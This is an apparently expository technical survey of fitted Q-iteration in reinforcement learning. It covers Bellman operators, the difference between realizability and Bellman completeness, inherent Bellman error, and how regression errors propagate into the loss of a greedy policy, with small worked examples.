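# Fitted value iteration and Bellman error minimisation under realizability: when they converge

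## Value iteration and its approximation by regression

Reinforcement learning is the study of how to choose a sequence of actions when each action earns a reward and also affects what happens next. Many of its methods estimate a value function, which gives the expected total future reward from each situation. Fitted value iteration estimates this function by solving a series of ordinary regression problems. It uses the current estimate to predict values one step ahead, fits a new estimate to those predictions, and repeats.

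Ordinary regression with enough data finds the true function whenever the class of functions it searches contains that function, a condition called realizability. Fitted value iteration has no such guarantee. Its estimates can grow without bound even with unlimited data and a class that contains the true value function. This happens because of how regression interacts with value iteration, an older and much more stable algorithm.

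### Values and Bellman operators

The standard model of the problem is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability distribution over the next state $s'$ that depends only on $s$ and $a$. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes a reward $t$ steps away count $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Its value function is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards:

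$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\ \Big|\ s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the largest value of $Q^\pi(s,a)$ over all policies $\pi$, and a policy that always takes the action with the highest $Q^*$ is optimal. Policy evaluation means estimating $Q^\pi$ for a given policy, while control means finding $Q^*$.

Take two states, A and B, with $\gamma=0.9$. In A, staying earns 1 and moving to B earns 0. In B the only action is to stay, which earns 2. Staying in B forever is worth $2/(1-0.9)=20$, so moving from A is worth $0.9\times 20=18$. Always staying in A is worth only 10, and staying for one step and then moving is worth $1+0.9\times 18=17.2$. So $Q^*$ is 17.2 for staying in A, 18 for moving and 20 for staying in B.

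These calculations all use the same relation, that a value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value at the next step. The Bellman operators turn this relation into an update that applies to any estimate $f$:

$$(T^\pi f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',a')\big],\quad a'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s'),$$

$$(T^* f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big].$$

The operators $T^\pi$ and $T^*$ have unique fixed points $Q^\pi$ and $Q^*$, respectively. When a statement holds for both, $T$ stands for either operator and $Q$ for its fixed point. Value iteration starts from any function $f_0$ and applies $T$ repeatedly. In the example, starting from $f_0 = 0$ and applying $T^*$ gives the following iterates.

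| Round | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 3.42 | 5.42 | 14.58 |
| $Q^*$ | 17.2 | 18 | 20 | 0 |

Moving overtakes staying in the third round, long before the numbers themselves are close. The largest error shrinks by the factor 0.9 each time, and no problem with this discount factor can do worse. To see why, write $\|f\|_\infty$ for the largest absolute value of $f$ over all state-action pairs (the maximum norm) and compare the updates of two functions $f$ and $g$. The rewards cancel. Under $T^\pi$ what remains is $\gamma$ times an average of $f-g$, and an average cannot exceed the maximum. Under $T^*$ the remainder contains a difference of two maxima, but $|\max_{a'}f-\max_{a'}g|\le\max_{a'}|f-g|$, so the same bound holds. Hence

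$$\|Tf-Tg\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|f-g\|_\infty .$$

An operator with this property is a contraction, and Banach's fixed-point theorem gives it exactly one fixed point. Setting $g=Q$ and repeating the step $k$ times gives $\|f_k-Q\|_\infty\le\gamma^k\|f_0-Q\|_\infty$, so the iterates converge geometrically from any starting point. In the example, getting the error below 0.01 takes 73 rounds, and it would take 986 with $\gamma=0.99$.

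### Fitted Q-iteration

Exact value iteration needs a table with one entry for every state-action pair, and it needs the transition probabilities to compute the expectation. Neither is available for a robot with continuous joint angles. In *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005) instead use the data a learner usually has, a finite and often sparse set of observed transitions $(s,a,r,s')$. Regression on these transitions replaces both the table and the transition probabilities, because it extends the estimate to pairs absent from the data and averages over the randomness in the next state.

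Their algorithm, fitted Q-iteration (FQI), takes $n$ transitions and a function class $F$, such as linear functions of some features, regression trees or neural networks. Starting from some $f_0$, round $k$ has two steps:

1. For each transition, compute the target $y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}f_{k-1}(s_i',a')$.
2. Choose $f_k$ in $F$ to minimise $\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2$.

The next round keeps the same inputs and recomputes only the targets. After the last round, the learner's policy takes the action with the highest fitted value in each state. Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) adapts this method to a fixed policy $\pi$ by replacing the maximum in the target with the average of $f_{k-1}(s_i',\cdot)$ under $\pi$.

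Given $(s,a)$, the mean of the target is exactly $(Tf_{k-1})(s,a)$. Jamieson, in *Fitted Q-Iteration*, a lecture for a University of Washington course, points out why this makes each round a clean regression problem: the function that the round is choosing appears only in the prediction, never in the target. With unlimited data the consequence is easy to work out. Let $\mu$ be the data distribution, meaning the distribution of state-action pairs in the data, and define the weighted squared norm

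$$\|f\|_{2,\mu}^2=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mu}\big[f(s,a)^2\big].$$

The expected squared loss then splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(s,a)-y)^2\big]=\|f-Tf_{k-1}\|_{2,\mu}^2+\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid s,a)\big].$$

The variance term depends on $f_{k-1}$ but not on $f$, so it does not affect the choice of $f$. The regression therefore returns the member of $F$ closest to $Tf_{k-1}$ in the weighted norm, which is the projection of $Tf_{k-1}$ onto $F$, written $\Pi_\mu Tf_{k-1}$. The map $\Pi_\mu T$ is the projected Bellman operator, and fitted iteration with unlimited data is value iteration with $\Pi_\mu T$ in place of $T$.

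The weights matter even then. Suppose that in the example $F$ contains only functions that give both actions in A the same value. Starting from $f_0=0, the exact update at A is 1 for staying and 0 for moving. The fitted value is 0.5 if the data from A contain both actions equally often, and 0.9 if nine in ten transitions from A are stays. More data in the same proportions will not remove the difference between these fits.

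The projection also complicates the contraction argument. When $F$ is closed and convex, projecting two functions cannot move them further apart in the weighted norm. However, the Bellman operator contracts in the maximum norm, and in general it does not contract in the norm of an arbitrary data distribution. The composition of the two may therefore not contract in either norm. van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, trace the instability of FQE to this mismatch. One solution is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that $F$ contains the Bellman update of each of its members, so the projection leaves these updates unchanged.

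### One gradient step, many steps or a full fit

Running every regression to completion is expensive with a neural network, and many methods stop early. Temporal-difference (TD) learning takes a single gradient step towards the target and then computes a new target. For policy evaluation with a linear estimate $f(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$, where $\phi$ is a vector of features, $\theta$ the parameters and $\alpha$ the step size, the update after one transition is

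$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\phi(s,a)\big(r+\gamma\,\phi(s',a')^\top\theta-\phi(s,a)^\top\theta\big).$$

Q-learning does the same for control, with a maximum over $a'$ in the target. Deep Q-networks (DQN), the neural-network version of Q-learning, keep the target fixed for longer by computing it from a target network, a frozen copy of the main network that is overwritten every $K$ steps, with $K$ typically on the order of 1000. Other methods move the copy slowly towards the main network, a variant that *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) traces to actor-critic algorithms, which train a separate policy alongside the value function. TD learning thus takes one step per target, DQN takes many, and FQI is the limit as the number of steps goes to infinity.

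Weissmann, Aach and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning*, treat this as two nested loops: an outer loop of value iteration and an inner loop that approximates each Bellman update by gradient descent. Write $E_n$ for the largest value error at the start of outer round $n$ and $\eta_n$ for the expected error of the inner loop in that round. The triangle inequality and the contraction property then bound the expected error after the round by

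$$\gamma E_n+\eta_n .$$

If every inner loop errs by at most $\eta$, the bound levels off at $\eta/(1-\gamma)$. A crude fit is good enough early on, when the contraction removes more error than the fit adds, but not near the solution. For the tabular case, with a separate parameter for every state-action pair, Weissmann and colleagues show that $K$ should grow geometrically, in proportion to $\gamma^{-2n/3}$ (about 7 per cent per round at $\gamma=0.9$), and that even the best constant $K$ increases the number of samples needed by a logarithmic factor.

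Wu, Greenwald and Parr (2025) show in *A Unifying View of Linear Function Approximation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* that, for linear policy evaluation, TD, partial fitting and FQI are all iterative methods for solving the same system of linear equations, but they multiply its residual by different matrices. TD converges on some problems where FQI does not, and the reverse also happens, so the scale does not run from unstable to stable. An example with one parameter shows how TD can converge when FQI diverges. Suppose the data contain a single state-action pair with feature 1 and reward 0, always followed by a pair with feature −2, and let $\gamma=0.9$. A full fit replaces $\theta$ with $-1.8\,\theta$, so the estimate alternates in sign and grows. One gradient step with $\alpha=0.1$ replaces it with $0.72\,\theta$, so the estimate shrinks to the correct value of zero. Holding the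 target fixed for 11 steps multiplies $\theta$ by −0.92, and the iteration still converges, but at 12 steps the factor is −1.01 and it diverges.

### Bellman error and value error

What a learner wants to know about an estimate $f$ is its value error, $f-Q$, and computing that requires the answer. The Bellman error, $f-Tf$, involves only $f$ and the transition model. It is zero everywhere exactly when $f=Q$, and in the maximum norm it limits the value error. Since $Q=TQ$,

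$$\|f-Q\|_\infty\le\|f-Tf\|_\infty+\|Tf-TQ\|_\infty\le\|f-Tf\|_\infty+\gamma\,\|f-Q\|_\infty ,$$

and moving the last term to the left gives

$$\|f-Q\|_\infty\le\frac{\|f-Tf\|_\infty}{1-\gamma}.$$

No better constant is possible. Adding 5 to every entry of $Q^*$ in the two-state example gives Bellman errors of only 0.5, because the estimate at the next step is also too high and cancels nine tenths of the error. Errors of opposite sign at successive states increase the Bellman error instead. An estimate that is 1 too high at both actions in A and 1 too low in B has a Bellman error of 1.9 at the move from A to B. Its largest Bellman error is nearly four times that of the shifted estimate, although its value error is a fifth as large.

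*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) proves a stronger version: one function can have a smaller absolute Bellman error than another at every state-action pair without having a smaller value error at any of them. The inequality above still holds, because it bounds the value error of a single function and does not compare two functions. A more practical difficulty is that regression on sampled data controls an average squared error under $\mu$. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, note that this is much weaker than controlling the maximum. A large Bellman error at a pair that rarely appears in the data barely affects the average. Bounding the value error from this average requires a further assumption about which pairs the data cover.

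### Three questions behind the word "converges"

The founding papers on fitted iteration all discuss convergence, and they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Convergence can mean that the sequence of estimates approaches a limit. Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved this for fitted value iteration with a class of regression methods that includes k-nearest-neighbour averaging, by examining whether the fitting step expands or contracts distances between functions. Ernst and colleagues define the convergence of FQI the same way, requiring the iterates to approach some function in the maximum norm, whichever function that is. With their regression trees, the iterates converge if the tree structure stays fixed from round to round. A variant that chose new splits each time had no such guarantee but consistently performed better. Its estimates still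 stayed below the largest reward divided by $1-\gamma$, because each prediction is an average of targets.

Convergence does not guarantee that the limit is the true value function. Gordon observed that an approximate algorithm for one environment can be an exact algorithm for a different one, so an iteration may converge to the solution of the wrong problem. Similarly, in the two-state example where both actions in A share a value, FQI with unlimited data converges to a shared value of 17.27 if the data contain the actions equally often, and 14.21 if nine in ten are stays. The true values of the two actions are 17.2 and 18 in both cases.

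Both of these questions arise even with unlimited data. A third question is how many transitions the method needs, and early experiments were encouraging. Riedmiller (2005), in *Neural Fitted Q Iteration*, ran FQI with a small neural network on a simulated pole-balancing task. With 50 random training episodes of about six steps each, 23 of 50 runs learned to balance the pole in every test. With 200 episodes, equivalent to about two minutes of real time, all 50 did. Munos and Szepesvári (2008), in *Finite-Time Bounds for Fitted Value Iteration*, bounded the error after a finite number of samples and rounds when the learner can draw samples from a simulator. In their bounds, the error that remains as the number of samples grows depends on how far Bellman updates of functions in $F$ can fall outside $F$, rather than on the distance from $F$ to the true value function, which would determine the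 remaining error in ordinary regression.

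## What realizability requires and how it differs from Bellman completeness

Realizability requires only that $F$ contain the true value function, whereas Bellman completeness requires $F$ to contain the Bellman backup of every function the learner might produce, including functions far from the true value function.

### Versions of realizability

Realizability means $Q^*\in F$ for control and $Q^\pi\in F$ for evaluating a policy $\pi$. In general, neither condition implies the other. In the earlier example with the actions stay and move, $Q^*=(17.2, 18, 20)$, with values in the order A-stay, A-move, B-stay. The policy that always stays in A has $Q^\pi=(10, 18, 20)$. The class of all multiples of $Q^*$ contains $Q^*$ but not $Q^\pi$.

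A stronger version, which *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) calls all-policy realizability, requires $Q^\pi\in F$ for every policy $\pi$. It implies both weaker conditions, because $Q^*$ is the value function of an optimal policy. In the example, every policy has a value function of the form $(x, 18, 20)$ with $x$ between 10 and 17.2, so the two-parameter linear class of functions $(a, 18b, 20b)$ contains all these value functions.

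*On the Role of General Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classifies such assumptions by their number of targets. Those with a single target, such as $Q^*\in F$, are realizability-type, while those with one target for each member of another class are completeness-type, including all-policy realizability, despite its name. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) treats $Q^*\in F$ as the weakest of the usual assumptions for offline reinforcement learning (learning from a fixed dataset).

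Approximate versions replace membership with a distance. The obvious distance is $\inf_{f\in F}\|f-Q\|$, the value error of the best function in the class. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, instead use the smallest squared Bellman error, $\inf_{f\in F}\|f-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2$. In the maximum norm the choice hardly matters, because a function with value error $\varepsilon$ has a Bellman error of at most $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$, and the earlier bound with the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ covers the reverse. In the weighted norm one error can be small while the other is large, because a next state may lie outside the data. Mao and colleagues also distinguish weaker versions in which $F$ has to match the target only at the state-action pairs that some policy, or one specified policy, can reach.

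### A regression target that changes every round

Ordinary regression has a fixed target, so once $F$ contains it, the only harm in enlarging $F$ is that the regression needs more samples. In round $k$ of FQI the target is $Tf_{k-1}$, and realizability guarantees that $F$ contains it only when $f_{k-1}=Q$, meaning the learner has already found the solution.

Jiang and Xie derive Bellman completeness from what the earlier rounds need. Each regression requires $Tf_{k-1}\in F$, and the random data determine which functions $f_{k-1}$ will appear, so the assumption covers all of them:

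$$Tf\in F\quad\text{for every } f\in F.$$

This is completeness for policy evaluation when $T=T^\pi$ and for control when $T=T^*$. Chen and Jiang state a more general form with a second class $G$, requiring $Tf\in G$ for every $f\in F$. $F$ contains the candidate value functions, and $G$ only has to contain their updates. FQI uses one class for both, while direct minimisation of the Bellman error can use separate ones.

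Chen and Jiang show that a finite, non-empty class that is complete in the one-class sense is also realizable. Start from any $f\in F$ and apply $T$ repeatedly. Every iterate stays in $F$, and its distance to $Q^*$ shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ each time, so no function can recur until the sequence reaches $Q^*$. Since $F$ is finite, the sequence must reach it. For an infinite class, the argument also requires the class to contain its limits. For instance, the iterates of exact value iteration from $f_0=0$ form a complete class, since the update of each is the next one, but their limit $Q^*$ is not a member. Linear classes with finitely many features do contain their limits. Two-class completeness does not imply that $F$ is realizable, since $F=\{0\}$ and $G=\{T0\}$ satisfy it whatever $Q^*$ is, so realizability of $F$ needs a separate assumption.

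Realizability does not imply completeness, even when the class contains $Q^\pi$ for every policy $\pi$. In the example, the class of functions $(a, 18b, 20b)$ contains every $Q^\pi$. Updating such a function gives $0.9\times 20b=18b$ at A-move and $2+18b$ at B-stay. Since the value at A-move is still $18b$, the update belongs to the class only if the value at B-stay is $20b$, which happens only at $b=1$.

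Completeness for control does not imply all-policy realizability either. A counterexample uses two separate copies of the example, where $F$ is the set of all functions that give corresponding pairs in the two copies the same value. Rewards and transitions are identical in the copies, so $F$ is complete for $T^*$. But a policy can stay in A in the first copy and move in the second. Under that policy, staying in A is worth 10 in the first copy and 17.2 in the second, so no function in $F$ matches the policy's values in both copies.

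If $F$ contains $T^*f$ for every function $f$, inside or outside $F$, then all the other conditions hold. For any policy $\pi$, if $f$ assigns to every action in $s'$ the value of following $\pi$ from $s'$, the maximum over actions has no effect. Then $T^*f=Q^\pi$, so $F$ contains $Q^\pi$.

| Condition | $F$ must contain | It implies |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability for one policy | $Q^\pi$ | neither completeness nor $Q^*\in F$ |
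| Realizability for control | $Q^*$ | realizability for optimal policies |
| All-policy realizability | $Q^\pi$ for every $\pi$ | both conditions above |
| Completeness for control | $T^*f$ for every $f\in F$ | $Q^*\in F$, if $F$ is finite or contains its limits |
| All updates in $F$ | $T^*f$ for every function $f$ | all of the above |

### Why a richer class can be less complete

The inherent Bellman error measures how far a class is from completeness:

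$$\mathcal I(F)=\sup_{f\in F}\ \inf_{g\in F}\|g-Tf\|.$$

The inherent Bellman error is the largest error, over all functions in $F$, when each function's Bellman update is replaced by its best approximation in $F$. The two-class form takes the best approximation from a second class $G$ instead. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019) traces the idea to a 2003 paper by Munos and defines separate versions for $T^*$ and $T^\pi$.

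In a two-step example, state A leads to state B with reward 0, and B ends the episode with reward 1. Each state has one action, and no discounting is needed because every episode ends. The pair $(x,y)$ denotes the function with value $x$ at A and $y$ at B. The Bellman update maps $(x,y)$ to $(y,1)$, and the true value function is $(1,1)$.

| Class | Updates of its members | Inherent Bellman error (maximum norm) |
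|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | $(1,1)$ | 0 |
| $(1,1),\ (0,5)$ | $(1,1),\ (5,1)$ | 4 |
| $(1,1),\ (0,5),\ (5,1)$ | $(1,1),\ (5,1),\ (1,1)$ | 0 |

Adding $(0,5)$ to the class creates a new regression target, $(5,1)$. The closest function in the class is $(1,1)$, which differs from the target by 4 at state A. Adding $(5,1)$ as well makes the class complete, because the Bellman update of $(5,1)$ is already in it. All three classes are realizable. The size of the completeness violation depends on the norm. For the second class, it is 2.83 in the weighted norm if half the data come from A, and 0.4 if only 1 per cent do.

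Enlarging $F$ can raise or lower the inherent Bellman error because $F$ appears twice in the formula. More functions give more choices for $g$, which can lower the error, but they also add updates to approximate, which can raise it. Ordinary regression has only the first effect. The class containing only $Q$ and the class of all functions both have an inherent Bellman error of zero, and the error can rise and fall many times between them. In the two-class form, enlarging $G$ while $F$ stays fixed never raises the error.

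Chen and Jiang describe completeness as much less desirable than realizability for this reason. In *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Zanette notes that expanding the class, the standard remedy for a poor fit, may make the violation of completeness worse. Mao and colleagues add that more data cannot compensate, since adding a single function can leave a constant gap in performance. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly describes the assumption as odd, because one would not expect an extra function to make learning significantly harder.

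For linear classes the violation can be extreme. Munos and Szepesvári note that the inherent Bellman error is infinite in the classic counterexamples of Baird and of Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, where the class represents the target exactly and fitted value iteration diverges. For policy evaluation there is a simple reason. Suppose that a linear class $F$ contains $Q^\pi$ and that some $f\in F$ has an update at distance $\delta>0$ from $F$. The function $f_c=Q^\pi+c(f-Q^\pi)$ also belongs to $F$ for any $c>0$, and its update is

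$$T^\pi f_c=Q^\pi+c\,(T^\pi f-Q^\pi),$$

which lies at distance $c\delta$ from $F$. Letting $c$ grow makes the distance as large as one likes. Without a bound on the coefficients, a realizable linear class therefore has an inherent Bellman error of either zero or infinity.

FQI can still find the true values when the inherent Bellman error is large. In the two-step problem, suppose the class is $\{(1,1),(0,5)\}$ and FQI starts from $(0,5)$. The target is $(5,1)$, which is closer to $(1,1)$ than to $(0,5)$ under any data distribution, so FQI reaches the true values, $(1,1)$, in one round. The class $\{(1,1),(5,5)\}$ has the same inherent Bellman error, 4, but FQI can fail with it. Suppose FQI starts from $(5,5)$ and three quarters of the data come from A. The target is again $(5,1)$, and the mean squared error is 4 for $(5,5)$ and 12 for $(1,1)$, so FQI stays at $(5,5)$ forever.

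Fitted value iteration can converge even when the inherent Bellman error is infinite, as it is for the linear class of all functions $(c,c)$. Each fit replaces $c$ with $wc+(1-w)$, where $w$ is the share of data from A, so the iteration converges to 1 whenever any data come from B. Completeness is therefore sufficient but not necessary for convergence.

Zanette's refinement of the inherent Bellman error explains part of this gap. It takes the worst case only over functions $f$ in the class whose Bellman error is at most $r$. The refined error is therefore also at most $r$, because $f$ itself approximates $Tf$ to within $r$. A class that violates completeness badly overall may thus violate it only mildly among the functions that nearly satisfy the Bellman equation.

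### Problems in which completeness holds

A tabular class contains every function of the state and action, so it is trivially complete. If rewards range from 0 to $r_{\max}$, the class remains complete when its values are restricted to between 0 and $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, because the Bellman operator keeps functions within those limits.

The best-known structured case is the linear MDP, a Markov decision process whose rewards and transition probabilities are both linear in known features $\phi(s,a)\in\mathbb{R}^d$:

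$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_r,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s').$$

Substituting these into the Bellman operator gives

$$(T^*f)(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\Big[\theta_r+\gamma\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\max_{a'}f(s',a')\Big].$$

The bracketed vector does not depend on $(s,a)$, so the update is linear in $\phi$ even when $f$ is not. A linear MDP therefore satisfies the strongest condition in the first table, and the linear class contains every $Q^\pi$ as well as every update. Analyses with finite data usually also bound the size of the coefficients, and they then need extra assumptions to keep updates within that bound.

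A low-rank MDP has the same factorisation, but the learner need not know $\phi$. Jiang and Xie point out that if the true features belong to a known set of candidates, the union of the corresponding linear classes is still complete, because every update lies in the class built from the true features. The union is generally not a linear class, which makes it harder to search.

Conversely, Jiang and Xie show that if a linear class contains the update of every function, the problem must be a linear MDP. Completeness alone is not enough, although an earlier paper claimed that it was. Their counterexample sets all rewards to zero and uses functions that depend only on the action. Every update is then a constant, so the class is complete however complicated the transitions are. The same example shows that linear MDPs are a narrower class than the overlap of linear completeness and all-policy realizability,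 with which Che's tutorial identifies them. With zero rewards, every $Q^\pi$ is zero, so both conditions hold without any linear structure in the transitions. For problems with a fixed number of steps, however, *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) shows that a minor modification turns a problem with linear $Q^\pi$ for all policies into a linear MDP, which is complete.

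State abstractions provide a third case. An abstraction groups states, and its class contains the functions that, for each action, take the same value at every state in a group. The abstraction is a bisimulation if states in the same group have the same rewards and the same probability of moving to each group. The class is then complete, because for any $f$ in the class, the best value at the next state depends only on that state's group, so states in the same group have equal updates.

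Chen and Jiang prove that the converse also holds for these classes. If two grouped states have different rewards, the update of the zero function separates them. If their rewards agree but they reach some group with different probabilities, the update of the function equal to 1 on that group and 0 elsewhere separates them. Grouping states by $Q^*$ alone guarantees realizability but not completeness. The functions $(c,c)$ in the two-step problem are an example, since A and B have equal values but different rewards.

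A function class can be approximately Bellman complete when the problem is smooth, meaning that rewards and transition densities change gradually with the state. Averaging over the next state then turns any bounded function into one that also changes gradually, with a slope limit that does not depend on how jagged the original was. A class that approximates all functions within that limit has a small inherent Bellman error, even if it also contains much rougher functions. Munos and Szepesvári show that for smooth problems the error of fitted value iteration can vanish if the number of samples and the richness of the class grow together in a suitable way.

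### How natural is the assumption?

Chen and Jiang offer a construction that works without any such structure. Suppose the designer has a finite set $\mathcal M$ of candidate models of the environment, one of which is correct. Let $F$ contain the optimal value function of every candidate, and let $G$ contain the update of each of those functions under each candidate's Bellman operator. Because the correct model is among the candidates, $F$ is realizable and $G$ contains the true Bellman update of every function in $F$. The class $G$ has at most $|\mathcal M|^2$ members. The number of samples in the standard bounds grows with the logarithm of the class size, so the larger class requires only modestly more data. With 1,000 candidates, the natural logarithm rises from 6.9 for $F$ to at most 13.8 for $G$.

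Jiang and Xie describe a version for a single class, which starts with one function and repeatedly adds the updates of all current members under every candidate model. After $k$ rounds, the class contains the result of every sequence of up to $k$ updates to the starting function. The true update of a member may take $k+1$ updates to reach, but dropping the first one changes the result by at most $\gamma^k$ times the range of possible values. With $\gamma=0.9$, 44 rounds bring this error below 1 per cent of the range. The logarithm of the class size is then at most about 304 for 1,000 models, which is larger than before but still far from exponential.

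Zanette, by contrast, calls completeness too strict to hold in practice. Mao and colleagues support this view with a counting argument. Suppose a generic class, chosen without knowledge of the problem, needs $e^C$ functions to be sure of containing one unknown target. Completeness then requires approximations to about $e^C$ targets, and a generic class would need $e^{e^C}$ functions to contain them. The usual bounds grow with the logarithm of the class size, which here is $e^C$, so they would require a number of samples exponential in $C$.

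These arguments make different assumptions about what the designer knows. In the construction from models, the designer computes each additional function by updating a known function under a known model, and so need not search a generic class for it. The counting argument does not assume that knowledge. It does not show that every complete class must be enormous, since a linear MDP has one with $d$ parameters. But the construction is of little use to someone who chose value functions because they had no list of models. Chen and Jiang acknowledge this, and observe that a learner with such a list could use a model-based method instead.

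Current work is split in the same way. *Finite-Time Bounds for Average-Reward Fitted Q-Iteration* (2025) assumes completeness but acknowledges that the assumption looks strong. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) proves its calibration guarantees without assuming completeness, although an inherent Bellman error appears in one of its other bounds.

### What data can reveal

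In regression, one can test whether a class is rich enough by comparing it with a larger one on held-out labels, but transition data contain no labels for $Q$. Jiang and Xie illustrate the difficulty with just two candidate functions, one of them exactly $Q^\pi$. Standard methods such as fitted Q-evaluation and Bellman residual minimisation cannot reliably select the right one without an additional class that represents the updates. Comparing each function with its own targets does not solve the problem, because the squared difference includes the variance of the targets, which depends on the function.

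Incompleteness is easier to detect, at least in one direction. Fix a function $f\in F$, compute its regression targets, and fit them once with $F$ and once with a richer class $G$. Both fits use the same targets, so the variance cancels from the difference in expected loss. With enough data, the loss of $F$ minus the loss of $G$ equals

$$\inf_{g\in F}\|g-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2-\inf_{g\in G}\|g-Tf\|_{2,\mu}^2 .$$

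A clearly positive difference on held-out data shows that $F$ is incomplete, and the difference is a lower bound on the squared inherent Bellman error in the weighted norm. A difference of zero is much weaker evidence of completeness, because $G$ may miss the same part of the update that $F$ misses, and another function in $F$ may have an update that $F$ fits worse.

Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, proposes a related diagnostic for linear classes. It fits value functions to data from a random policy and checks whether the held-out Bellman residuals grow with the number of steps in the problem. Growth is a reason to suspect that completeness fails, but randomness in the next state also contributes to these residuals. Steier thinks completeness can rarely be checked in practice.

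No test can detect Bellman errors on transitions that are missing from the data. If the data from the two-step problem contain only the transition from A to B, the function $(5,5)$ satisfies the Bellman equation on every observed transition, but both its values are wrong by 4. The function $(1,5)$ has the correct value at A and a Bellman error of 4 there. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* builds the same two cases from a single transition and shows that the errors can be arbitrarily large.

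The way a learner represents states can also prevent it from estimating Bellman error. Chen and Jiang discuss a construction by Sutton and Barto in which two environments produce indistinguishable data for a learner that sees only the values that functions in $F$ assign to each state. The same function has different Bellman errors in the two environments, so the learner cannot determine the correct error from any amount of data. The class in that construction is not realizable, and Chen and Jiang prove that this obstacle does not arise in small tabular problems with realizable classes and evenly spread data.

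A designer who knows the transition probabilities can check Bellman completeness exactly in some cases. For policy evaluation with linear functions of $d$ features, it takes $d+1$ checks: the reward function and the expected next-step value of each feature under $\pi$ must all be linear in the features. These checks are enough because the Bellman update of any linear function is the reward plus a weighted sum of those expected values. They are not enough for control, where the update takes a maximum over actions, because the maximum of a sum of functions is generally not the sum of their maxima.

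## Convergence when the function class is Bellman complete

When $F$ is Bellman complete, it contains every regression target. If the data are also unlimited and include every state-action pair, each round returns exactly $Tf_{k-1}$, so fitted iteration matches exact value iteration and converges to $Q$. With a finite dataset, each round introduces an error that carries into the next round's targets. The guarantee for finite data depends on how these errors accumulate.

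### From regression errors to a policy's loss

Let $e_k$ be the regression error in round $k$, so that

$$f_k=Tf_{k-1}+e_k .$$

As with the partial fits in the first section, the contraction property gives

$$\|f_k-Q\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|f_{k-1}-Q\|_\infty+\|e_k\|_\infty .$$

The same inequality bounds the error of $f_{k-1}$ in terms of $f_{k-2}$, and so on back to $f_0$. Substituting each into the next yields

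$$\|f_k-Q\|_\infty\le\gamma^k\|f_0-Q\|_\infty+\sum_{j=1}^{k}\gamma^{k-j}\|e_j\|_\infty .$$

Each later round discounts an error by a factor of $\gamma$, so at $\gamma=0.9$ an error made ten rounds before the end contributes about a third of its original size. If the error in each round is at most $\varepsilon$, the discounted errors sum to at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which also bounds the value error once the starting term is negligible.

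This argument does not require the estimates to converge. Chen and Jiang point out that FQI on a fixed dataset may oscillate forever, and that the guarantee still holds. In that case, the iterates stay within a small distance of the true values.

For policy evaluation the derivation ends here. In control the learner wants a good policy, so one more step converts value error into lost reward. Suppose $f$ has value error at most $\delta$, and let $\hat a$ be the action with the highest fitted value in state $s$ and $a^*$ the optimal action. Then

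$$Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,\hat a)\le f(s,a^*)+\delta-f(s,\hat a)+\delta\le 2\delta ,$$

because $f(s,a^*)\le f(s,\hat a)$. A single wrong choice therefore costs at most $2\delta$. The greedy policy may make one at every step, and the discounted sum of these costs is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\delta=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, the loss of the greedy policy in the limit is at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

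The bound on loss in terms of value error cannot be improved in general. In the two-state example from the first section, staying in A is worth 17.2 and moving to B is worth 18. Estimating both at 17.6 gives a value error of 0.4 and a tie between the actions. A greedy policy that breaks the tie by staying will stay forever and earn 10 instead of 18, a loss of exactly $2\times0.4/(1-0.9)=8$.

The square in the denominator makes the guarantee very sensitive to the discount factor. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.01$. At $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is 2, a fifth of the largest possible return. At $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is 200, which is vacuous because no policy can earn more than 100. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 1 at that discount factor would require per-round errors of at most 0.00005.

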